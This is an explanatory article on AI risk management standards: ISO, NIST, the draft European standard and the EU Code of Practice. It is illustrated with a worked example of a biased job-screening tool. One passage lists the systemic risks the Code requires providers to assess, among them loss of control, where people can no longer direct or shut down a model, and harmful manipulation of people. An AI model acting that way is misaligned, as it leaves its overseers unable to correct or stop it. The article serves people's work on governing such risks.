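# Standardised Risk Management Procedures for AI Systems and Their Role in Evaluation and Transparency Requirements

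## What a standardised risk management procedure is

A standardised risk management procedure is a published sequence of steps for finding the ways a product or system could cause harm, judging how serious they are, reducing them and recording the result. Makers of medical devices have long followed one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Its *Medical devices* (2019), known as ISO 14971, replaced a 2007 edition. For artificial intelligence (AI), the main documents all date from 2023 or later and come from a few bodies. ISO writes its AI standards with the IEC, a sister organisation for electrical technology. NIST is the US government's standards agency. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC have a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which drafts standards at the request of the European Commission.

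A standardised risk management procedure specifies the steps a company must follow, but not the result it must reach. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, describes two approaches to writing safety standards. A committee can study the known hazards of one product and write design rules for them, or it can specify only a method, which each manufacturer applies to the hazards it finds in its own product. Procedures for AI take the second approach. The draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, requires the company behind an AI system to set objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but does not set an acceptable level itself. AI systems are probably too varied for a standard to prescribe more than a method. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre,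 similarly says that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every system.

A legal duty to test an AI system requires a standardised risk management procedure that specifies what to test and what result counts as a pass. A duty to disclose also requires one, because a company must identify and record risks before it can disclose them.

### Hazard, harm and risk

An electric kettle illustrates the basic terms. The boiling water in it is a *hazard*, which Guide 51 defines as a "potential source of harm". *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. In this case, it is a scald. The hazard leads to harm only through a chain of events, called a *risk scenario*. For example, the cord hangs over the edge of a worktop, a small child pulls it, and the kettle tips and spills the water on the child.

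*Risk* combines the probability that the harm occurs with the severity of the harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51 breaks the probability down into exposure to the hazard (how often the child is in the kitchen), the occurrence of a hazardous event (the tug on the cord) and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm (unlike a toddler, an adult may jump back). The guide gives no formula for combining probability and severity. By its definition, the same kettle carries a higher risk in a home with toddlers than in an office, which is why the guide's procedure starts by identifying the users.

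A *risk control* is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. For the kettle, it might be a shorter cord, a locking lid or a line in the instructions. Guide 51 uses the term "risk reduction measure", while ISO 14971 uses "risk control" for the whole process of choosing measures and putting them in place.

*Residual risk* is the risk left after the controls are in place. Even with a kettle that has a short cord and a locking lid, people will sometimes pour boiling water over their own hands. Every product has some residual risk, so ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, rather than freedom from all hazards. They also advise standards writers to drop the word "safe" where it adds no information, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" as a guarantee.

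### Two meanings of risk

In the kettle example, risk means harm to somebody, but general management uses the word differently. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, the guideline for organisations of any type and size, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's, and an effect is any deviation from what it expected, good or bad. An exchange-rate swing that doubles a firm's profit is a risk in this sense. ISO 31000 describes the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value".

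Product safety standards do not cover the risks that organisations face. ISO excludes business risk management from the scope of ISO 14971, and CEN-CENELEC state that prEN 18228 is not for managing these risks.

A hypothetical example shows how much the two meanings can differ. A software company sells a tool that scores job applications, and an employer interviews only the applicants with the highest scores. In EU law, the software company is the *provider*, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the employer is the *deployer*, which uses the system professionally. Suppose the tool's model gives applicants lower scores for gaps in employment.

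The employer wants to fill its vacancies quickly, cheaply and with competent people. The tool's flaw makes it miss some good applicants, but plenty of others remain, and rejected applicants seldom learn why they heard nothing, so a complaint is unlikely. The tool also saves recruiters hours of work, and under ISO 31000 that saving counts as an effect on objectives just as much as the small loss of applicants does. A risk manager could honestly list the tool as low risk in the company's records.

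A woman who spent two years caring for a parent faces the hazard every time she applies to this employer, and she will face it at other employers too if they buy the same tool. She could lose interviews, income and the chance to compete on equal terms. She cannot avoid or limit the harm because she does not know about it. The hours recruiters save do not make the harm to her less likely or less severe. The same tool is therefore high risk in the product safety sense.

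The gap between the two results can narrow if an organisation adopts fair treatment of applicants as an objective, because harm to applicants then becomes a deviation from its objectives. ISO 31000 allows this. It counts people affected by a decision as stakeholders, and it calls for top management to address the organisation's voluntary commitments as well as its obligations. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), numbered ISO/IEC 23894, adapts ISO 31000 to AI and goes further by directing organisations to consider how AI systems affect fairness, privacy, employment and human rights. Still, the product safety tradition includes harm to outsiders in its definition of risk, while in the ISO 31000 tradition such harm counts through the organisation's objectives, and management decides how much weight to give it.

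Older product safety standards define harm as damage to health, property or the environment, and a job applicant who never gets an interview has not directly suffered any of these. CEN-CENELEC have therefore had to widen the definition. Their draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and includes damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only where it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. JRC notes that fundamental rights are a new element even for a standard modelled on existing product safety standards. Severity is easier to grade for a burn than for an unfair rejection, and the draft devotes an annex to fundamental rights.

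A note in ISO/IEC 23894 warns that standards define "risk" in significantly different ways, which often confuses people trying to carry out a risk management process correctly. JRC found that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, should address risks to individuals. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (September 2024) reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop the risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC. The newsletter gives only "the specificities of the European context" as the reason, but the difference JRC found is probably part of it.

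In the AI Act, "high-risk AI system" is a legal category. A system falls into it chiefly because its intended purpose appears on a list that includes employment, and no one has to measure its risk first. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, points out that a system can be high-risk in law while a measurement in context finds only modest residual risk, or the other way round. If the provider of the screening tool removed the penalty for employment gaps and every other flaw, the tool would carry less risk but would very probably still be high-risk in law.

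### The main documents

The AI documents divide roughly along the same line. ISO/IEC 23894 belongs to the organisational tradition. It adopts the definitions of ISO 31000 and follows its clauses, adding advice where AI calls for it. For three of the eight general principles, it gives no specific guidance beyond ISO 31000. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), numbered ISO/IEC 42001, shares its main title with ISO/IEC 23894 but sets requirements for a *management system*, meaning the policies, roles, processes and reviews an organisation uses to manage risk.

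NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), or AI RMF, is voluntary guidance that NIST is now revising. It covers both meanings of risk, since the summary mentions harm to organisations as well as to individuals, communities, society and the planet. In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile for systems that produce text, images and other content. According to Dhiman, the profile covers twelve risk areas that generative AI creates or makes worse, and lists more than two hundred suggested actions.

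The European documents prioritise risks to people outside the company. PrEN 18228 is meant to become a *harmonised standard*, a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The EU has a separate code for general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many different applications run. This is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), and its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the AI Act.

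| Document | Author | Date | Purpose | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO/IEC | February 2023 | Adapts ISO 31000 for organisations that develop, supply or use AI | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC | December 2023 | Sets out a management system for AI | Certifiable requirements |
| AI RMF | NIST | January 2023 | Helps organisations manage AI risks and build trustworthy systems | Guidance |
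| Generative AI Profile | NIST | July 2024 | Extends the AI RMF to generative AI | Guidance |
| prEN 18228 | CEN-CENELEC | May 2026 (draft) | Gives providers a process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Support for a law, the EU AI Act, once final |
| Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Samwald and colleagues | July 2025 | Gives developers of the most capable models a way to manage severe risks | Support for a law, the EU AI Act |

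### The common cycle

The documents share most of their steps, despite their different aims. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) uses the plainest vocabulary. It divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and splits these into 72 subcategories, each a short description of something an organisation should have in place.

*Govern* covers the whole organisation. Leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, staff know their roles and receive training, and the organisation keeps an inventory of the AI systems it uses. NIST treats this function as cross-cutting, so it runs alongside the other three.

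In *Map*, the organisation works out what one particular system is for, who will use it, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. It records how likely and how large each impact is, and how much risk it will tolerate. For the screening tool, someone should notice at this stage that employment gaps are more common among carers and people who have been ill. By the end, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

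*Measure* is the testing function and the largest, with 22 subcategories. The organisation chooses metrics, starting with those for the most significant risks identified in the map function, and tests the system under conditions similar to those of deployment. It also records any risks it cannot measure or chooses not to. People who did not build the system take part in the assessments. One subcategory calls for the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe and that the residual risk is within the organisation's tolerance.

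In *Manage*, the organisation uses the findings to determine whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. It ranks the risks, plans responses to the serious ones and documents the residual risk for buyers and users. After release, it monitors the system, handles incidents and maintains a way to switch the system off.

ISO 31000 and prEN 18228 cut the same work into different pieces. The table sets them side by side, with clause numbers in brackets.

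| Step | ISO 31000 | AI RMF | prEN 18228 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility and plan the work | Framework (5) | Govern | Management responsibilities, competence, plan (4.2, 4.3, 4.5) |
| Describe the system's use and fix the criteria | Scope, context and criteria (6.3) | Map, with govern | Risk acceptability criteria (4.4); intended purpose and foreseeable misuse (6.2) |
| Find the hazards | Risk identification (6.4.2) | Map | Risk identification (6.2) |
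| Estimate the risk | Risk analysis (6.4.3) | Map and measure | Risk estimation (6.3) |
| Compare the risk with the criteria | Risk evaluation (6.4.4) | Measure and manage | Risk evaluation (7) |
| Test the system | No clause of its own | Measure | Testing (8) |
| Reduce the risk | Risk treatment (6.5) | Manage | Risk control (9) |
| Judge what risk is left | No clause of its own | Measure and manage | Residual risk (9.3) and overall residual risk (10) |
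| Review, and watch the system in use | Monitoring and review (6.6) | Measure and manage | Review (11); pre-market and post-market activities (12) |
| Keep records | Recording and reporting (6.7) | All four functions | Risk management file (4.6) |

Two terms in the European column recur throughout AI risk work. *Risk acceptability criteria* are the rules, fixed in advance, that set how much risk may remain. The *risk management file* is the set of records that the procedure produces. The word "evaluation" has two meanings that are easily confused. In the AI field, an *evaluation* is usually a planned test of a model or system that yields evidence about its capabilities, performance or risks. In ISO 14971 and related standards, *risk evaluation* is the comparison of an estimated risk with the criteria, which does not require running the system.

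The clauses of prEN 18228 are ordered much like those of ISO 14971, which run from risk analysis through risk evaluation and risk control to overall residual risk, a review and the period after production. The most visible addition is a clause on testing, which is absent from both ISO 14971 and ISO 31000, a standard for organisations of all kinds. There is good reason to include it for AI, because the JRC expects providers to demonstrate through testing, against suitable metrics and thresholds, that their risk controls work.

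That expectation also shows that the clause numbers don't set the order of the work. Testing is clause 8 and risk control is clause 9, but a provider can only test a control after building it. NIST says its functions are not a checklist or necessarily an ordered set of steps, although most users will start with the map function once governance is in place. ISO/IEC Guide 51 describes a loop in which the manufacturer estimates the risk, reduces it if it is not tolerable, and estimates it again. The Code of Practice works in much the same way. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code's safety chapter requires developers to identify and analyse risks before a release or significant update, decide whether the level of risk is acceptable, mitigate where it is not, and repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable.

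Dhiman argues that comparisons like the table above, now common among consultants and compliance teams, make the documents look more interchangeable than they are because they hide differences in legal status, scope and definition of risk. The objection is fair, and NIST's AI RMF provides a small example. It lets an organisation respond to a serious risk by mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. An employer can transfer the risk of the screening tool through a contract that makes the software company pay for any lawsuit. This lowers the employer's own risk but does not help the applicant with the two-year gap. An employer could therefore fill in every row of the table while counting only its own losses, and a reader could not tell from the steps alone.

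## Identifying hazards and estimating risk

The first half of the cycle produces a list of the ways an AI system could harm people, with an estimate of the risk from each. Under prEN 18228, a CEN-CENELEC draft, the provider first states the system's intended purpose and lists the misuse it can foresee. It then identifies the system characteristics that affect risk, looks for hazards and the scenarios they could lead to, and estimates the size of each risk. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, so the wording may still change.

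### Purpose and misuse

The *intended purpose* is the use the provider has in mind, including its context and conditions. CEN-CENELEC take the definition from the AI Act, and it covers what the provider states in sales material as well as in the instructions and technical documentation. Marketing can therefore widen the hazard analysis. For example, if the instructions for the screening tool describe ranking applications for office jobs, but the provider promises in a brochure that it works well for any role, the provider also has to look for hazards in the hiring of nurses and lorry drivers.

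*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. It can be deliberate or accidental. For example, a recruiter with 300 applications may stop checking those that a screening tool scores low, or an employer may run the tool on its own staff to choose whom to lay off. The provider must still analyse these cases even if its instructions forbid them, because misuse by definition departs from the intended purpose.

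NIST's *Map*, the agency's guidance on the map function, covers the same ground and adds practical advice. It suggests examining how a change to a model's objective affects the number of candidates who get a job interview, and whether a method without AI would work better. If mapping the risks is too difficult, the organisation may decide not to deploy the system. NIST also suggests treating a supplier that hampers risk mapping as a sign of increased risk. That advice would matter to the software company if it had built its tool on another firm's model and could not find out what data the model was trained on.

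### The chain from hazard to harm

CEN-CENELEC add a *hazardous situation* between the hazard and the harm, which is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to the hazard. The table shows the whole chain for the screening tool.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A model that marks down gaps in employment |
| Risk scenario | A carer with a two-year gap applies, the tool gives her a low score, and the recruiter does not look further |
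| Hazardous situation | Her application is in the batch that the tool scores |
| Harm | She loses a fair chance of an interview |

The hazardous situation arises at the point in the scenario where someone becomes exposed to the hazard. It needs a separate term because a flawed model on a developer's laptop harms nobody, and because risk estimates usually start with the number of people exposed.

The draft counts any interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if it causes no material loss and the person affected never knows about it. A job applicant who never learns why she heard nothing back may therefore have suffered harm under this definition. Whether a penalty for employment gaps interferes with her rights is a legal question. The penalty could amount to indirect sex discrimination if more women than men interrupt their careers to care for relatives.

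CEN-CENELEC also define *vulnerable groups* as people whose circumstances or protected characteristics expose them to more risk than they would otherwise face. The draft gives job loss as an example of a temporary circumstance and also mentions people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood. On this reading, many of the screening tool's applicants belong to a vulnerable group, so the provider cannot treat them as a rare exception.

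### Finding the hazards

A provider can apply all of these definitions correctly and still fail to notice that the screening tool penalises applicants for employment gaps. ISO/IEC 23894 includes an annex of common *risk sources* to help providers find such problems. *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute, lists seven sources. The questions in the table show how a team might apply them to the screening tool.

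| Risk source | A question about the screening tool |
|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | Do normal careers look different in another country or trade? |
| Lack of transparency and explainability | Can a recruiter see why an application scored low? |
| Level of automation | How many low-scored applications does a person read? |
| Machine learning | Did the past hiring decisions in the training data already disfavour people with gaps? |
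| System hardware issues | What happens to applications that arrive while a server is down? |
| System life cycle issues | Does anyone repeat the checks after an update? |
| Technology readiness | Does the technique have a track record in hiring? |

ANSI also lists 11 objectives, such as fairness, privacy and safety. A team that pairs every source with every objective has 77 prompts, and none mentions employment gaps. Someone on the team has to know who tends to have such gaps and think of it at the right moment.

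For this reason, the guidance emphasises who takes part. NIST recommends teams with a range of backgrounds and lived experience, early contact with the communities a system affects, and an assessment team independent of the developers. ISO/IEC note that stakeholders can help define fairness and identify what counts as bias in a system. The European Commission's risk assessment method for products makes identifying the person at risk a separate step, between finding the hazard and describing how it may cause harm. This would help with the screening tool, because a developer who asks which applicants the tool might harm is more likely to think of carers than one who only asks how the software might fail.

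### A first estimate

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 8,000 qualified applicants who go through the tool each year have a gap in employment. The tool wrongly marks down 15% of them, against 5% of other qualified applicants. Recruiters correct one error in five, so four in five stand. The number of wrongful rejections among people with gaps is then:

8,000 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 960 a year

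If the tool made errors about these applicants only as often as it does about others, the number would be:

8,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 320 a year

The difference, 640, is the excess that comes from the penalty for gaps. The total, 960, is also useful because it includes all the harm to applicants with gaps. A provider that removed the penalty completely would still have 320 wrongful rejections to account for.

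An applicant with a gap has a 12% probability of wrongful rejection per application (0.15 × 0.8), compared with 4% for an applicant without one. If she applied to ten employers that all use the tool and the results were independent, she would have a 72% chance of at least one wrongful rejection but almost no chance of ten. But the same model processes the same gap each time, so the results are probably correlated. In the extreme case, all ten employers wrongly reject 12% of applicants with gaps, and none wrongly reject the rest. The average is 1.2 wrongful rejections per person in both cases, but the harm to the people in that 12% is much more severe.

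Some inputs are also harder to obtain than others. The software company can measure the 15% in a test, but somebody has to watch recruiters at work to find out how often they correct errors, and that rate may fall once they get used to the tool. If they stop checking altogether, which is a foreseeable misuse, the estimate rises from 960 to 1,200.

Severity is harder to estimate than probability. CEN-CENELEC define it as a measure, not necessarily numerical, of the possible consequences of a hazard. Losing an interview is less severe than losing a job, and it harms somebody who has been out of work for a year more than somebody who is looking for a change. NIST accepts anything from a red-amber-green scale to simulations and econometric methods, as long as the organisation applies its scale uniformly to all its AI systems.

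### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a grid with categories of probability on one side and categories of severity on the other. The assessor chooses one of each, and the cell where they meet gives the rating. Matrices are popular because they take minutes to fill in, need little data and make sense to managers at a glance. This is a simple one for the screening tool, with severity measured in wrongful rejections:

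| Probability in a year | Minor (under 100) | Moderate (100 to 1,000) | Severe (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (over 50%) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Medium (10% to 50%) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Low (under 10%) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose the provider is worried about two possible faults. A software update has a 60% chance of garbling applications from one brand of phone, which would cause 110 wrongful rejections. A planned retraining has a 45% chance of producing a model that penalises part-time work, which would cause 900. The matrix scores the phone fault 6 and the retraining fault 4, so the provider deals with the phone fault first. But the expected number of wrongful rejections is 66 for the phone fault (0.60 × 110) and 405 for the retraining fault (0.45 × 900), about six times as many.

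The penalty for employment gaps illustrates a different problem, which is that the matrix can miss a large reduction in harm. The penalty is already being applied, so its probability is high, and 960 wrongful rejections count as moderate, which gives a rating of 6. If the provider removes the penalty, wrongful rejections fall by two-thirds to 320, but the rating stays at 6 because 320 also counts as moderate.

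Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed risk matrices mathematically and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example under 10%. Results are worst when severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, points out that a random ranking does better than the matrix in this situation, and that the situation is quite common. AI risks probably often follow the same pattern, with many frequent small errors and a few rare disasters. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives more examples, including two fuel-leak hazards from Cox's work that a matrix ranks in the wrong order. Assessors' habits add further errors. A *Journal of Petroleum Technology* article on matrices in the oil industry lists "centering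 bias", the tendency to avoid the extreme categories.

Talbot, a risk practitioner, defends matrices, objecting that Cox's paper uses a poor example of severity definitions and almost no descriptions of likelihood. Talbot also quotes Cox's own conclusion that matrices should be "used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". Clearer categories would make assessors more consistent, but detail would still be lost because every cell covers a range. Narrower categories could separate 960 from 320, but some other pair of unequal risks would then share a cell. A matrix is a reasonable tool for a first sort, or for harms that nobody can count. Where a provider has numbers, it should record them next to the rating.

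### Quantitative models

The calculation that gave 960 is a small *event tree*. An event tree starts from one event and branches at each point where things can go differently. Of the 8,000 applicants with gaps, 6,800 get a fair score and 1,200 get a wrongly low one. Recruiters correct 240 of the low scores and leave 960 uncorrected. A *fault tree* works backwards from the harm. A wrongful rejection requires a wrongly low score *and* a recruiter who does not correct it. The low score can come from the penalty for gaps *or* from an ordinary error.

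In *probabilistic risk assessment*, analysts build such trees for as many credible accidents as they can find and assign a probability to each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The method assumes that engineers can list in advance the main ways a system may fail. That assumption works for a reactor with well-understood parts but fits large language models badly, because they operate in open-ended settings, their reasoning is opaque and their mistakes can look like good answers.

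Wisakanto and colleagues, whose framework Jackson and colleagues describe, have tried to adapt the method by replacing the list of component failures with a systematic search through four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what it has the means to do, and the areas of life it can affect. Assessors trace paths from these aspects to harms, and from harms back to the aspects that make them possible. They then assign each risk a band instead of a single probability and record their assumptions.

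Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim for numbers. Their method, designed for severe risks from advanced AI, works roughly as follows:

1. Analysts choose representative scenarios, such as one type of attacker using one method against one type of target.
2. They split each scenario into how often someone tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage results.
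3. They estimate these quantities without AI, using historical data.
4. Experts look at an AI model's scores on relevant tests and estimate how much the model would change each quantity.
5. A computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges thousands of times and calculates the damage each time, a technique called *Monte Carlo simulation*. The result is a range for the expected yearly damage.

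For the screening tool, the last step would replace the fixed inputs with ranges. If the tool's error rate for people with gaps could be from 10% to 20%, and recruiters might correct between 10% and 30% of errors, the number of wrongful rejections would be between 560 and 1,440. A provider that reports only the single estimate of 960 conceals this range.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied the method to cyberattacks. They used two common tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators, and took estimates from both human experts and language models simulating experts. AI increased the risk across the types of attack they modelled, in some scenarios by giving attackers new abilities and in others by letting them attack more often or letting less skilled people take part.

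All of these methods produce an estimate before release. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose to keep estimating afterwards. They define AI risk as expected harm:

R = Σ L(ω) × p(ω)

Here ω is a possible outcome, p(ω) is its probability and L(ω) is the size of the harm it would cause. If each wrongful rejection counts as one unit of harm, R for applicants with gaps is 960 a year. Their system monitors an AI system in use and keeps updating its estimate of the risk from the data, the hardware and the model. The formula doesn't resolve the hardest questions about severity, because people still have to decide how to measure harm and how much of it to allow.

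### How good are the inputs?

The usual objection to quantitative risk models is that their inputs are guesses, and much of the evidence for this comes from people who build the models. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, who found problems with every kind of input. Test scores indicate whether an AI model has an ability, but not how often people would use it to cause harm. Incident reports are incomplete, and it is often hard to tell what part AI played. Expert judgment is expensive, and few people know both AI and the relevant field well. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet and colleagues (2025) add that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. Using language models in place of experts costs less, but it makes estimates of AI risk depend partly on AI.

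The structure of a risk model can also mislead. Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues regard as rarely justified. The number of possible links between pairs of inputs also grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. The screening example has such a link, because recruiters who share the tool's bias against employment gaps will correct fewer of its errors about people with gaps than about other people. The true figure could therefore be higher than 960. *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams of how each factor depends on others, can represent such links and take in new evidence, but they need many more estimates. A very detailed model built on thin data may give a false sense of accuracy.

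Risk models also include only the scenarios that analysts thought of, so the workshop participants suggested that many current estimates are lower bounds. Analysts cannot check estimates for catastrophes against experience either, because the catastrophes have not happened. Flood insurers, by contrast, can compare their models with decades of flood records.

These objections are strongest for rare, extreme events and much weaker for harms like those of the screening tool, which happen hundreds of times a year and which a provider can count. An assessor who ticks "low probability" in a matrix is also guessing, and leaves less for anyone else to check. With a quantitative model, an analyst can at least change one input at a time to see which guess affects the result most. Jackson and colleagues also recommend comparing several models. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage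 but still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, which is enough for some decisions.

### Models without a single purpose

The first step of the procedure does not work for a general-purpose AI model, because the model has no single intended purpose. It can write software, tutor a child and score job applications, and its provider will not know about most of the products that other companies build on it. The Code of Practice therefore starts from types of severe harm instead of a stated use. It calls these *systemic risks*, and they are tied to the abilities of the most advanced models.

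In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code, the experts who led the drafting assumed that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs to the class these duties cover if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts warned that hundreds of models might pass that threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold.

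Each of these providers must always assess four risks, which CSET lists:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats**, such as a model helping someone to make a weapon.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer direct a model or shut it down.
- **Cyber offence**, where a model carries out attacks on computer systems or makes them easier.
- **Harmful manipulation**, where a model influences people's beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways.

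The provider must then search for other risks. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), an appendix to the Code focuses this search on risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include major accidents and damage to democratic processes. Where the scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, under the Code, providers should also look ahead by considering how fast people are adopting models and how fast the models are improving.

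The penalty for employment gaps shows how far the wider search might extend. If thousands of employers used screening tools built on one general-purpose model, a bias in that model could affect applicants across a whole labour market, and it would concern fundamental rights. But a much simpler model can also penalise employment gaps, so the risk does not depend on the most advanced abilities. The model's provider would probably have grounds to leave the risk off the list, and the software company that sells the screening tool would then have to find it.

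For every risk on the list, the provider writes scenarios and then analyses them. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, which reproduces the Code's commitments, lists five elements of the analysis: gathering information that does not depend on the model, running evaluations, modelling the risk, estimating it, and monitoring the model after release. These elements can overlap, and the provider may need to repeat them. Although the Code covers models, not finished systems, the provider should also consider the software that others can be expected to build around the model.

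The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what the phrase means. Two providers could both follow the Code but use different methods, so nobody could compare their published estimates. Risk modelling is most developed for cyber offence, where analysts share MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps attackers take. Two teams can therefore at least break an attack into the same steps. The other three risks on the Code's list have no equivalent catalogue.

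## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

The provider of the screening tool has estimated 960 wrongful rejections a year among qualified applicants with employment gaps. It also needs risk acceptability criteria, set before any testing, to decide whether it can sell the tool.

Suppose it skips this step. It retrains the model, tests it and finds that the tool now wrongly marks down 11% of these applicants instead of 15%. The sales manager calls this a success because the error rate has fallen by more than a quarter, but the company's lawyer calls it a failure because the rate for other applicants is 5%. They already agree on the result, so more testing cannot settle the argument. The company also has a financial reason to side with the sales manager. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) says that AI developers likewise have strong incentives to argue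 in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and that a limit set in advance makes this harder.

In later steps, testers use the criteria to work out how precise a result has to be, and engineers use them to decide when they can stop adding controls.

### What the documents require

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must be able to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act does not set an acceptable level. CEN-CENELEC also leave the level to the provider, but their draft standard, prEN 18228, covers how to choose it. Management needs a policy for setting the criteria, and there are separate processes for the residual risk from individual hazards and the overall residual risk. The draft defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so the provider cannot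 rely only on what its own managers find acceptable. A note describes consulting stakeholders as useful when defining the criteria.

The draft also has an annex on objective evidence (data that support a claim) for the criteria. For the screening tool, this would presumably include data on how often recruiters make mistakes without the tool.

NIST recommends that organisations define their risk tolerance, but the AI RMF does not prescribe one. Koessler and colleagues find that it gives little guidance on how to define or use one. The Code of Practice asks providers of the most capable models to define measurable *risk tiers*, or bands of increasing risk, and to explain why they consider a risk acceptable. Under all three documents, one provider of a screening tool could set a limit of 8% and another 12%, and a buyer would have to find out how each company chose its number.

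### Ways to choose a level

The provider in the example compares its tool with what employers would do without it. It finds that recruiters reading applications themselves wrongly mark down 8% of qualified applicants with gaps. It therefore decides that the tool may wrongly mark down at most 8% of these applicants, and that it must show this with 95% confidence. The present version fails because it wrongly marks down 15%.

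The second half of the rule guards against a tool passing by luck. If the provider tried the tool on 100 qualified applicants with gaps and it wrongly marked down 7, the measured error rate of 7% would be below the 8% limit. But a tool with a true error rate of 10% would make 7 or fewer errors in about one such test in five. The rule therefore requires a test that a tool with a true error rate above 8% would pass at most 5% of the time.

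A tool exactly at the limit would cause 512 wrongful rejections a year (8,000 × 0.08 × 0.8), compared with 960 now. The rule counts the tool's errors before recruiters correct any, so even if recruiters stopped checking, applicants with gaps would on average be no worse off than without the tool.

European transport regulation has a similar principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". It requires a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that AI developers make such comparisons too, but against different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. A baseline that moves with each release can hide a large increase in risk. If each new model may carry 5% more risk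 than the one before, the risk doubles after 15 releases even though every release passes the comparison. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem.

The screening tool's baseline has other weaknesses. The recruiters' 8% may include their own prejudice against people with gaps, and the rule would then make that unfairness the standard. The provider could also get a looser limit by studying careless recruiters.

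A stricter principle, from British safety law of 1974, is *ALARP*, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". It requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Many industries combine ALARP with two fixed limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce, a risk below the lower limit needs no further reduction, and ALARP applies in between. For the UK nuclear industry, the limits on the risk of death to a member of the public are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year.

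Suppose the screening provider has reached 8% and could reach 6% for €50,000. That would prevent 128 wrongful rejections a year (8,000 × 0.02 × 0.8), at a cost of about €390 each in the first year. The provider could stop at 8% under its own rule, but under ALARP it would have to continue unless the cost was grossly disproportionate, so somebody would have to decide how much a fair chance of an interview is worth. Critics of ALARP object that this test is vague, and some also say that the principle stifles innovation.

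Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Such limits may be less objective than they look. Koessler and colleagues reviewed several industries and found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere. Many use the same limit of one in a million a year for an individual's risk of death, but limits for accidents that kill many people differ widely. In a survey they cite, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths is one in a million for the transport of dangerous substances in the UK and one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. A company that borrows a limit can therefore choose between values that differ by a factor of 100,000.

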